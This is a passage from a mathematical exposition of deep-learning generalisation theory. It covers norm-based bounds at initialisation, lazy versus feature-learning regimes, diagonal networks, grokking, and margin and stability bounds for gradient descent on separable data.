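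The path norm of the distance was far smaller than the standard path norm and hardly changed with the width. Lei and Xie then evaluated their bound with all its constants and compared it with seven published bounds and one based on the standard path norm. These included the bounds of Golowich and colleagues; Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky; Neyshabur and colleagues; and Magen and Shamir. Lei and Xie left out the smoothness parameter in Magen and Shamir's bound because a ReLU has no finite one. Only their own bound stayed below 1 in every setting.

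A value below 1 is a modest result on these tasks. It limits the gap for a ramp loss, so the training loss still has to be added, and guessing between two equally common classes gives an error rate of only 0.5. Training was also short, stopping when the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 passes over the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR10. With batches of 256 images, that is at most about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 2,000 on CIFAR10. Longer training under the logistic loss can move the weights further from their initial values, which would increase $\kappa$. The theorem covers only two-layer networks, and Lei and Xie leave deeper ones to future work.

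### The bounds before any training

To find how much of each bound is present before the weights move, we assume $m=2^{18}$, $d=1{,}024$, $n=13{,}007$ and inputs of length 1. The experiment used Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme in which the variance of a weight is usually 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit.

- The hidden layer has $md$ weights of variance $2/d$, so its Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{2m}=724$.
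- The output layer has $m$ weights of variance $2/m$, so $\|v\|$ is about $\sqrt2$.
- The product of the two norms, divided by $\sqrt n$, is $1{,}024/114=9.0$.
- For an input of length 1, $\langle w_j^0,x\rangle$ has variance $2/d$. The ReLU removes half of the mean square, which leaves $1/d$ per unit and $m/d=256$ in total. The first term of Lei and Xie's bound is therefore $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{256}/\sqrt n=0.20$.

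The product of norms is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2d}\approx45$. This ratio does not depend on the width, since both terms grow like $\sqrt m$. The difference arises because a random weight vector in 1,024 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any given input, so the hidden layer's outputs are much smaller than its weights.

Lei and Xie state that the initial term does not increase with the width under Kaiming initialisation. This is true if the hidden weights have variance $2/m$, but not if they have variance $2/d$. The constants in their exact bound raise the initial term from 0.20 to 0.68. With $\delta=0.01$, the other terms add between 0.1 and 0.35, depending on how similar the images are to each other, so the whole bound starts between about 0.8 and 1. At four times the width, the initial term alone would be 1.35.

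Multiplying the initial hidden weights by $s$, with the output weights unchanged, multiplies the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer and every $[\langle w_j^0,x_i\rangle]_+$ by $s$. Both terms therefore grow by a factor of $s$, although $\kappa$ is still zero. The table gives the main terms of four bounds at initialisation, without constants and logarithms.

| Bound | $s=0.1$ | $s=1$ | $s=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
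| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.9 | 9.0 | 45 |
| Standard path norm | 0.7 | 7.2 | 36 |
| Separate limits for each unit (Neyshabur and colleagues) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Path norm of the distance (Lei and Xie) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

An untrained network is a single function chosen without the data, so its true gap is only the ordinary sampling error at every $s$. The initial term arises because the class lets the output weights take any value of length up to $b$, and larger hidden outputs widen the range of functions those weights can produce. Measuring the output weights from their initial values too would replace $b$ in this term with a limit on $\|v-v^0\|$, which would make the term vanish at initialisation. It would return, still multiplied by $s$, as soon as the output layer moved. In the trained networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, the output layer's distance from initialisation was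 nearly as large as its norm, so most of the reduction would be lost after training.

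## How the scale of the initial weights selects the trained network

Larger initial weights raise the bounds above before training begins, but the initialisation scale also affects training. A network with more weights than examples usually has infinitely many weight settings that fit the training set perfectly, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Two runs with the same data and architecture can therefore both reach zero training loss but have very different errors on new data.

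### Fixed features and learned features

Close to its initial weights $w^0$, a network is approximately linear in the weights:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w^0,x)+\langle\nabla f(w^0,x),\,w-w^0\rangle .$$

If this holds throughout training, the derivatives $\nabla f(w^0,x)$ act as fixed features of $x$, and training only finds coefficients for them. The network then behaves like a kernel method, which is a linear method that compares inputs through a fixed similarity function, in this case the neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(w^0,x),\nabla f(w^0,x')\rangle$. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the derivatives change substantially as the network adapts to the data.

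Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace the kernel regime to scale rather than to the number of weights. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\|f(w^0)-y\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2f(w^0)\|}{\|\nabla f(w^0)\|^2}\ll1,$$

where $f(w^0)$ is the vector of initial outputs. The loss can then fall a long way before the derivatives change much. Suppose that the output scales with the $L$-th power of the weights, as in a network of depth $L$ without biases. Multiplying the initial weights by $\alpha$ then multiplies the fraction by $\alpha^{-L}$. The initial outputs must stay bounded, which one can arrange by giving every unit a twin with the opposite output weight. For smooth networks that start with output zero, the theorem of Chizat and colleagues implies that the weights move a distance of order $\alpha^{1-L}$. With two layers, a start ten times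 larger leads to a movement about ten times smaller.

Width can have the same effect. If a two-layer network multiplies the sum of its $m$ hidden units by a factor that shrinks more slowly than $1/m$, it becomes lazy as $m$ grows. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ meets this condition, so the earlier calculation, in which the weights moved a distance independent of the width, describes the kernel regime.

In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, networks generalised worse in the kernel, or lazy, regime. They trained ReLU networks to fit a target network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. As the initial variance increased, the test error rose until it matched that of the linearised model. Convolutional image networks also got worse in the lazy regime, where they did no better than some classical linear methods.

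### A network that can be solved exactly

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition for one simple model, the diagonal linear network. It computes $\langle\beta,x\rangle$ with

$$\beta_j=u_j^2-v_j^2,\qquad u_j=v_j=\alpha\ \text{ at the start}.$$

The model can represent every linear predictor and nothing else, so any difference from ordinary linear regression comes from how the weights parameterise the predictor. Training uses gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the squared loss.

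Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta_j$, and let $G_j$ be its integral over the training time. The chain rule gives $\dot u_j=-2u_jg_j$ and $\dot v_j=2v_jg_j$, so $u_j=\alpha e^{-2G_j}$ and $v_j=\alpha e^{2G_j}$. Hence

$$\beta_j=\alpha^2\big(e^{-4G_j}-e^{4G_j}\big)=-2\alpha^2\sinh(4G_j).$$

The vector $g$ is always a combination of the training inputs, and so is $G$. If training ends with a perfect fit, the numbers $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_j/2\alpha^2)$ therefore also form a combination of the training inputs. This is the optimality condition for minimising the convex function

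$$Q_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha^2\sum_{j=1}^d q\!\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2,$$

among all $\beta$ that fit the data, because $q'(z)=\operatorname{arcsinh}(z/2)$. Gradient flow therefore selects the fitting predictor with the smallest $Q_\alpha$, although the training loss contains no penalty.

For small $z$, $q(z)\approx z^2/4$, so when $\alpha$ is large, $Q_\alpha(\beta)$ is close to $\sum_j\beta_j^2/(4\alpha^2)$ and training selects the predictor with the smallest Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norm. For large $|z|$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\ln|z|$, so as $\alpha\to0$, $Q_\alpha(\beta)/\ln(1/\alpha^2)$ tends to the $\ell_1$ norm, $\sum_j|\beta_j|$, and training favours predictors with few non-zero entries.

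In this example, the true rule is $y=x_1$ and the only training point is $x=(2,1)$, with label 2. Every $\beta$ with $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$ fits this point. Solving the equations above gives the following predictors.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Prediction at $(0,1)$, where the truth is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\to\infty$ | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
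| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $\to0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is larger in high dimensions. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian and the true $\beta$ have $r$ non-zero entries of size $1/\sqrt r$. Woodworth and colleagues note that on the order of $r\ln d$ examples are enough for the $\ell_1$ solution, while the $\ell_2$ solution needs on the order of $d$. Rademacher complexity gives the same scaling. Without label noise, the true predictor fits the data, so the $\ell_2$ solution has $\ell_2$ norm at most 1 and the $\ell_1$ solution has $\ell_1$ norm at most $\sqrt r$. The complexity of the first ball is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and that of the second is at most $\sqrt{2r\ln(2d)/n}$. With $d=10{,}000$, $r=5$ and $n=1{,}000$, these are 3.2 and 0.31. Small initial weights therefore lead to a solution for which a bound that adapts to the $\ell_1$ norm can be useful.

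How small $\alpha$ must be to come close to the smallest $\ell_1$ norm depends on the data. In the table, $\beta_2$ is close to $\alpha$, but if the input is $(1,\,0.9)$ and the label is 1, $\beta_2$ shrinks only like $\alpha^{0.2}$, so reaching 0.01 takes $\alpha=10^{-10}$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an exponentially small $\alpha$ always suffices, and that some problems may require one. The $\ell_2$ limit needs only a moderately large $\alpha$. Very small initial weights also slow training, because zero weights are a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes.

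In ordinary linear regression, gradient flow finds the fitting weights nearest to the initial weights, but in this model it does not. Minimising the Euclidean distance from the initial weights here amounts to minimising a different function of $\beta$ from the one gradient flow minimises. The two functions have the same two limits, but the distance-based one approaches the $\ell_1$ norm much faster as $\alpha$ falls. A bound can still validly use distance from initialisation, even though that distance does not determine which solution training finds in this model.

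With more layers, weight decay and a small initial scale $\alpha$ favour different solutions. For $\beta_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces $\beta$ is $\|\beta\|_1$, which the limit $\alpha\to0$ also minimises. If powers $D\ge3$ replace the squares, as in a deeper network, this limit still selects the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, and $\alpha$ no longer has to be exponentially small. But the smallest sum of squared weights, which weight decay favours, now corresponds to $\sum_j|\beta_j|^{2/D}$.

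*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that, at the same overall scale, making one layer's initial weights much larger than the other's also pushes a diagonal network towards the kernel regime. With $m$ hidden units per input, each with random weights of size $\alpha$, the initial predictor has size about $\alpha^2\sqrt m$, but $\alpha^2m$ determines the regime. If $\alpha^2=m^{-3/4}$, then $\alpha^2\sqrt m$ tends to zero and $\alpha^2m$ tends to infinity as the width grows, so a wide network can be in the kernel regime even though its initial outputs are tiny. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initialisations lay at the edge of the kernel regime.

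### ReLU networks on orthonormal inputs

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, compared two initialisation scales as the width $m$ grew. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 32 orthogonal unit-length inputs in $d=32$ dimensions, with standard Gaussian labels. The first initialisation was tiny and balanced, with each hidden weight vector having length $10^{-30}/\sqrt m$ and its output weight having the same size. The second was a uniform He initialisation, PyTorch's default for linear layers, with hidden weights between $\pm1/\sqrt d$ and output weights between $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Training stopped at a loss of $10^{-10}$ or after a million passes over the data.

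The squared norm of the trained weights approached the smallest value possible for a network that fits the data when training began from tiny weights, but kept increasing with the width under He initialisation. Much of that increase is present before training, since the $md$ hidden weights have variance $1/(3d)$ and their total squared norm is therefore about $m/3$. At $m=1{,}000$ this is 333, while the minimum for 32 such labels is about 16. Training did not remove this initial norm, but the learned function may be simpler than one would expect from the norm.

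The accompanying theory covers training from very small initial weights. Each hidden unit grows exponentially, so the loss alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops. At each drop, one unit reaches its final size and fits every remaining example on which it is active and whose label has the same sign as its output weight. Town and colleagues prove that the path of the weights converges to this sequence of jumps as $\alpha\to0$, with time sped up by a factor of $\ln(1/\alpha)$.

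A random unit is active on about half of the inputs, so each jump fits about half of the remaining examples with the right sign. Suppose that all $n$ labels are 1. Half the squared norm of a unit that fits $k$ examples is $\sqrt k$. The jumps then add up to about

$$\sqrt{n/2}+\sqrt{n/4}+\sqrt{n/8}+\dots\approx2.4\sqrt n,$$

compared with $\sqrt n$ for a single unit that fits everything and $n$ for a separate unit per example. In general, if $n_+$ labels are positive and $n_-$ negative, half the squared norm is at most $5(\sqrt{n_+}+\sqrt{n_-})\max_i|y_i|$ with high probability. For labels of similar size this is within a constant factor of the minimum. The width need only be of order $\ln n$ for the network to fit the data.

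The constant 5 does not improve with width, so the theorem does not explain why the norm approaches the minimum in the experiment. Town and colleagues leave this open. According to earlier results they cite, the exact minimum requires a width of about $2^n$, at which some unit is likely to be active on all examples of one sign.

A norm within a constant factor of the minimum does not guarantee generalisation here, because the inputs are orthogonal and their labels are unrelated, so there is no pattern to learn. With equal numbers of labels $+1$ and $-1$, the smallest possible path norm is $\sqrt{2n}$, so the complexity bound $2BR/\sqrt n$ stays at about 2.8 as $n$ grows.

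### Fitting first and generalising later

With large initial weights and weak weight decay, a single training run can pass through both regimes. The network first fits the training set but does badly on new data, and much later its test accuracy rises steeply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) reproduced grokking with a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024 that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of all pairs of numbers. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance and jumped to 100% only after roughly ten times as many steps. A larger initialisation scale or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

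They also proved that such a transition occurs in smooth networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights. Take a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ and an initial vector $\alpha\bar w$ with output zero. While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data. The penalty meanwhile shrinks the weights:

$$w(t)\approx\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar w .$$

The network remains a kernel classifier until $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is no longer large, at about $t=\frac1\lambda\ln\alpha$. After that, it can keep fitting the data only by changing direction, so it starts to learn features. For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, Lyu and colleagues prove that the network matches the kernel solution at time $\frac{1-c}\lambda\ln\alpha$. By time $\frac{1+c}\lambda\ln\alpha$, it has approached a solution that meets the optimality conditions for the largest normalised margin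 or, in regression, the smallest norm. At learning rate $\eta$, a time of $1/\lambda$ takes $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. In the addition experiment this is 5 million steps, the same order of magnitude as the observed delay.

Later work refined the account in which the norm slowly shrinks. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), weak weight decay in regression moves the network along the set of solutions that fit the training data, in the direction that reduces the norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the delay before the network generalises, which increases with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions. *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement under Adam, a widely used variant of gradient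 descent, in which the initial weights lie on an outer sphere, the memorising solutions lie inside it, and the generalising solutions form a core.

What makes the features change once the training labels are right? Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, point to the small errors that weight decay leaves behind. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the kernel is fixed, the share of the target that remains unfitted in a direction of kernel eigenvalue $\Lambda$ is

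$$\frac{L\lambda}{\Lambda+L\lambda}.$$

With $L=2$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the relative error is 0.2% at $\Lambda=1$ and 17% at $\Lambda=0.01$. It is therefore largest in the directions that the current features represent worst. In a reduced model of modular addition, these errors strengthen the features that the task needs, over a number of steps of order $1/(\eta\lambda)$. The predicted scaling appeared in a grid of 7,560 trained networks and in a smaller grid of transformers. Weight decay that was too strong prevented networks from generalising or even from fitting the training data.

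### What the norm leaves unexplained

The $1/\lambda$ timing does not prove that features change. Consider a linear predictor with $d>n$ whose initial weights have size $\alpha$. The part of $w$ at right angles to all the training inputs has no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay acts on it, and it shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$. On a new standard Gaussian input, it contributes an error of about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\sqrt{d-n}$. This falls below $\varepsilon$ at time

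$$t=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\alpha\sqrt{d-n}}{\varepsilon},$$

although the features never change. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in such models, and Pracher and colleagues accept that the timing alone cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

The norm falls in that example, but it can rise in a model from *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026). The label is $y=\pm1$, and the input consists of one weak but reliable feature $\varepsilon y$ and $d$ features $z$ of Gaussian noise. The predictor is $uv\,\varepsilon y+\langle w,z\rangle$, and its test accuracy is $\Phi(\theta/\|w\|)$, where $\theta=\varepsilon uv$ and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The noise weights $w$ quickly fit the training labels through chance correlations, while $\theta$ grows slowly because $\varepsilon$ is small.

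In one of Gning and Dohmatob's settings, $n=400$, $d=360$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. Without weight decay, a rough calculation gives $\|w\|^2\approx9$ after the first phase, when the noise weights alone classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly and test accuracy is still near one half. Then $\theta$ approaches 1 and $w$ approaches zero, so test accuracy tends to 100%. But if $u$ and $v$ start out equal, $u^2+v^2=2\theta/\varepsilon$ grows to 200, so the total squared norm increases about twentyfold while the network learns to generalise. Too much weight decay is harmful. Gning and Dohmatob show that at $\lambda=0.001$, $\theta$ tends to zero and test accuracy never reaches their target of 95%.

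A smaller norm does not always help, either. Lyu and colleagues constructed data with a large $\ell_2$ margin on which a diagonal linear network reached perfect test accuracy, then lost much of it as the late phase of training moved the network towards a sparse solution that did not suit the data. They also point out that the norm does not restrict which classifiers a ReLU network without biases can represent, and that the same is true of linear predictors.

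Which norm training reduces is just as important. For noiseless sparse regression with far more features ($d$) than examples ($n$), Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, construct a family of norms that differ from the $\ell_1$ norm by a factor of at most order $\sqrt{\ln(d/n)}$. Penalising with any of these norms drives the training error to zero, but as one parameter crosses a threshold, the error on new data jumps from zero to that of always predicting zero. Earlier work surveyed in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) also found delayed generalisation under penalties that favour sparsity or low rank. In neural networks, a norm-matched control in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) suggests that a change in the network's internal representation, rather than in its weight norm,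 signals that generalisation is about to occur.

A network trained with the logistic loss can leave the kernel regime without weight decay. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that if training continues indefinitely, it eventually leads to the feature-learning solution, however large the initial weights are. In the addition experiment without weight decay, test accuracy also eventually reached 100%, but gradually.

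### Optimal rates close to the start

Theory can prove most about the kernel regime, because linear methods are well understood. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, used this to obtain optimal regression rates for deep networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The activation is smooth and bounded, like the hyperbolic tangent, the output layer stays fixed, and the loss is the squared loss. Let $s>0$ measure how smooth the target is relative to the neural tangent kernel at infinite width, and let $\nu\in[0,1]$ measure the richness of that kernel's function space. If $2s+\nu>1$, the excess of the expected loss over its smallest possible value is of order

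$$n^{-2s/(2s+\nu)}$$

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the depth. This is the minimax rate for targets of this kind. The theorem requires about $n^{1/(2s+\nu)}$ steps and a width of at least $C^Ld\,n^{(2s+4)/(2s+\nu)}$ up to logarithms, for a constant $C$. Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rate with more steps and a greater width.

For $s=\frac12$ and $\nu=1$ the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. With $n=10{,}000$, training takes about 100 steps and the width has to exceed $10^{10}$, before counting the factors $d$ and $C^L$.

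The theorem sets no norm limit in advance, but the weights do have to stay close to their start. Zhou and colleagues prove that they do. After $k$ steps,

$$\|W(k)-W(0)\|_F^2\le4\eta k,$$

so 100 steps with $\eta\le1$ cover a distance of at most 20. The initial weights have variance 1, which gives a square hidden layer of width $10^{10}$ a norm of about $10^{10}$. The proof also bounds the mean squared difference between the network and the kernel method by a quantity proportional to $(\eta T)^4/m$. Training for twice as long therefore requires a network 16 times as wide, and the result does not extend to unlimited training at a fixed width.

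Symmetric initialisation makes the network even closer to a linear method. Units in the last hidden layer come in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is zero. The pairing also cancels the initial gradients of all earlier layers. The kernel therefore depends only on the weights of the last hidden layer, applied to random features from the layers below. The rate is optimal for targets that are smooth relative to this kernel. For other targets, a method that learns features may need far fewer examples, as the $\ell_1$ solution does in sparse regression. Zhou and colleagues describe guarantees for networks with substantial feature learning as an open problem.

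Outside the kernel regime, the exact results are mostly about special models such as diagonal networks and orthonormal inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) covers a broad class of smooth networks trained with weight decay, without requiring the weights to stay near their initial values. It divides the expected error into parts due to the data, imperfect fitting and the variation of the predictions between training inputs. Generalisation comes late if the fitting error becomes small before the variation has decayed. The variation decays if the output scales almost like a power of the weights and training stays long enough near the weights that minimise the training loss. These conditions concern the path of training, so the result predicts good generalisation only for runs that meet them.

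## Linear classifiers whose weights grow without limit

With the logistic loss and no weight decay, the weights cannot stay near their initial values if some choice of weights classifies the training data perfectly. Linear classifiers are the simplest case and have the most complete theory. The norm of their weights tends to infinity, but when a clear margin separates the classes, their error on new data has a bound that holds however long training lasts.

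### Why the loss has no minimum

Write $z_i=y_ix_i$, so that the margin of example $i$ is $\langle w,z_i\rangle$, and scale the inputs to length at most 1. The data are separable if some unit vector $u$ and some $\gamma>0$ satisfy $\langle u,z_i\rangle\ge\gamma$ for every $i$. The largest such $\gamma$ is the margin of the data, and the corresponding $u$ is the maximum-margin direction. For the logistic loss and any finite $w$,

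$$-\langle\nabla F_S(w),u\rangle=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\langle u,z_i\rangle}{1+e^{\langle w,z_i\rangle}}>0 .$$

The gradient is therefore never zero, and moving slightly along $u$ always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, combine this with the standard fact that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient to zero. The sum above can tend to zero only if every margin tends to infinity, so the norm of $w$ must also tend to infinity.

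The smallest example has one training point, $x=1$ with label 1, and one weight. Gradient flow from $w=0$ follows

$$\dot w=\frac1{1+e^w},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w+e^w=t+1 .$$

The weight is about 6.9 at $t=1{,}000$, 13.8 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$ and 20.7 at $t=1{,}000{,}000{,}000$, and it grows without limit. A bound proportional to the norm doubles between the first two of these times, although the predicted label has been 1 since training began. No fixed ball contains the whole run, but the run takes a long time to leave a large one. The weight reaches $B$ at time $e^B+B-1$, which is about 22,000 for $B=10$ and $2.7\times10^{43}$ for $B=100$.

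### The direction converges, but slowly

With more than one training point, the direction of $w$ matters as well as its length. Soudry and colleagues prove that for any separable data set,

$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w=u/\gamma$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$. The norm therefore grows like $(\ln t)/\gamma$, and the direction $w/\|w\|$ converges to $u$.

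The exponential tail of the loss explains this limit. Once all margins are large, example $i$ contributes about $e^{-\langle w,z_i\rangle}z_i$ to the negative gradient, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum. The weights then grow in a direction that is a non-negative combination of these examples, and this condition characterises the maximum-margin direction. The limit does not depend on the starting point or the step size, if the step size is small enough.

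The choice of optimiser or loss can change the direction to which the weights converge. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam classified all the training data correctly but did not approach the maximum-margin direction. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show that gradient descent converges to this direction for many losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

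The margin bound for linear predictors implies that the limit generalises well if $\gamma$ is large enough. But the distance between $w/\|w\|$ and $u$ shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, while the training loss falls like $1/t$. If we know only this distance, it must fall below $\gamma$ before we can be sure that every training example has a positive margin. That takes about $e^{1/\gamma}$ steps, or $2.7\times10^{43}$ for $\gamma=0.01$, even if we ignore the constants, so ordinary gradient descent needs a different argument. For the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues improve the rate to $(\ln t)/\sqrt t$ by enlarging the steps as the gradient vanishes, which would reduce the number of steps to about two million.

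### Shamir's proof for any number of steps

Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, avoids the slow rate by asking only for some large margin on most of the examples, rather than the largest margin on all of them. The proof is simplest for gradient flow from zero with the exponential loss $e^{-\langle w,z_i\rangle}$:

1. Let $w^*$ be any vector whose training loss is no higher than that of $w(T)$. The loss is convex and falls throughout training, so up to time $T$ the flow never moves away from $w^*$. The distance to $w^*$ starts at $\|w^*\|$, and hence $\|w(T)\|\le2\|w^*\|$.
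2. Suppose that the training loss at time $T$ is $\varepsilon$. The vector $w^*=u\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$ gives every example a margin of at least $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and so has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore $\|w(T)\|\le2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$.
3. Since the average loss is $\varepsilon$, at most a share $p$ of the examples can have a loss of $\varepsilon/p$ or more. All the others have a margin above $\ln(p/\varepsilon)$.
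4. Set $p=\varepsilon^a$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1, and divide the margin by the norm. On all but a share $\varepsilon^a$ of the examples,
$$\frac{\langle w(T),z_i\rangle}{\|w(T)\|}>\frac{(1-a)\gamma}{2}.$$
5. The training loss falls at a rate of at least $\gamma^2F_S^2$, so $\varepsilon\le1/(\gamma^2T)$.

The norm and the typical margin both grow like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so their ratio stays below $2/((1-a)\gamma)$ at any $T$. This ratio replaces the norm limit $B$ in the generalisation bound. It is finite because the data have a margin, even without a cap or penalty in the training method.

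With $\gamma=0.01$ and $T=10^8$, choosing $a=1/2$ guarantees a normalised margin of at least 0.0025 on 99% of the training examples. The argument from the limiting direction gave no guarantee before $10^{43}$ steps.

A standard margin bound completes the proof. If a linear classifier has a normalised margin of at least $\hat\gamma$ on all but a share $p$ of the training examples, its error rate on new data is at most of order $p+1/(\hat\gamma^2n)$ up to logarithms. This holds for every $w$ at once, whatever its length. Suppose that one unit vector has margin at least $\gamma$ on the whole distribution, not just on the sample. Choosing $a$ to suit $T$ then gives, with high probability and for all $T$ simultaneously, an error rate of at most order

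$$\frac1{\gamma^2T}+\frac1{\gamma^2n}$$

up to logarithms. The bound falls like $1/(\gamma^2T)$ until $T$ is about $n$ and then stays at $1/(\gamma^2n)$ for ever. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $n=100{,}000$, that final level is 0.001 before constants and logarithms, and a billion further steps do not raise it. No learning method can do much better on data of this kind.

Gradient descent with the logistic loss has the same guarantee with extra logarithms. For stochastic gradient descent, Shamir bounds the expected error rate of the average of all the weight vectors from the run.

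The dependence on $T$ is also close to the best possible. Take a sample in which most points are at $z=(1,0)$ and a small share $q$ are at $(-\frac12,3\gamma)$. At first the majority pulls the weights along the first axis, which gives the minority a negative margin. The minority has little influence on the gradient until the majority's losses are small. Shamir proves that gradient descent with a step size of at most 1 needs at least about $1/(25\gamma^2q)$ steps to classify the minority correctly. If the minority is a single example, this bound is of order $n/\gamma^2$.

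### Removing one example

Shamir's theorem bounds the error rate, while *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (Schliserman and Koren, 2022) bounds the expected logistic loss. Its proof relies on stability, which is how much the trained weights change when one example is left out, and does not use the margins of the trained classifier.

Let $w_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps on the full sample, and $w_t^{(i)}$ the weights after $t$ steps without example $i$. For a smooth convex loss, a small enough gradient step never moves two weight vectors further apart. Only the missing example can therefore separate the two runs, and in each step it adds at most $\eta/n$ times the length of its gradient to the distance between them. For the logistic loss this length is never larger than the loss on that example, because

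$$\frac1{1+e^u}\le\ln(1+e^{-u}).$$

Averaging over the choice of the missing example gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_T-w_T^{(i)}\|\le\frac\eta n\sum_{t=1}^TF_S(w_t).$$

The usual stability argument bounds each gradient by a constant, so its limit on the distance grows like $\eta T/n$ and is useless once $T$ exceeds $n$. Here the losses shrink during training, and their sum is at most of order $(\ln T)^2/\gamma^2$. In the one-point example, the loss summed over the first million units of time is about 14.

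The weights $w_T^{(i)}$ do not depend on example $i$, so their loss on it is a fair test. The expected generalisation gap is then at most twice the average distance. Together with the training loss, this yields

$$\mathbb E\,F(w_T)\le C\,\frac{(\ln T)^2}{\gamma^2}\Big(\frac1T+\frac1n\Big)$$

for a constant $C$. In many analyses, a lower training loss comes at the price of a larger gap. In this one, a lower training loss makes the bound on the gap smaller as well. With $K$ classes instead of two, $\ln(KT)$ replaces $\ln T$.

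### A ball that grows with the number of steps

A year later, Schliserman and Koren (2023), in *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found a shorter proof that returns to the fixed-ball bound. Let $\varphi$ be a decreasing function that lies above the loss at positive margins, such as $e^{-u}$ for the logistic loss. Choose $\varepsilon\le\frac12$ so that $\gamma^2\eta T\le\varphi^{-1}(\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon$. An argument like Shamir's first two steps shows that after $T$ steps the weights still lie within the radius

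$$B_T=\frac{4\,\varphi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\gamma}.$$

This radius depends on the loss, the step size, $T$ and the margin of the distribution, but not on the sample. The ball is therefore fixed before the sample is drawn, and a uniform convergence theorem applies to it directly. For the logistic loss with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, the radius is about 230 after a million steps and 690 after $10^{12}$ steps.

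The ordinary theorem for this ball would give a gap of order $B_T/\sqrt n$. Schliserman and Koren use a sharper version for smooth losses, in which the gap is of order $B_T^2/n$ when the training loss is close to zero. For a fixed step size, the expected loss is then at most of order

$$B_T^2\Big(\frac1T+\frac1n\Big)$$

up to logarithms. A norm limit is thus present after all, as a function of the training time. How fast it grows depends on the tail of the loss. The table treats $\gamma$ as a constant and leaves out logarithms in the last two columns.

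| Loss at a large margin $u$ | Growth of $B_T$ | Bound at $T=n$ | Bound at $T=n^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-u}$ | $\ln T$ | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| $e^{-\sqrt u}$ | $(\ln T)^2$ | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| $u^{-2}$ | $T^{1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $1$ |
| $u^{-1}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{1/3}$ |

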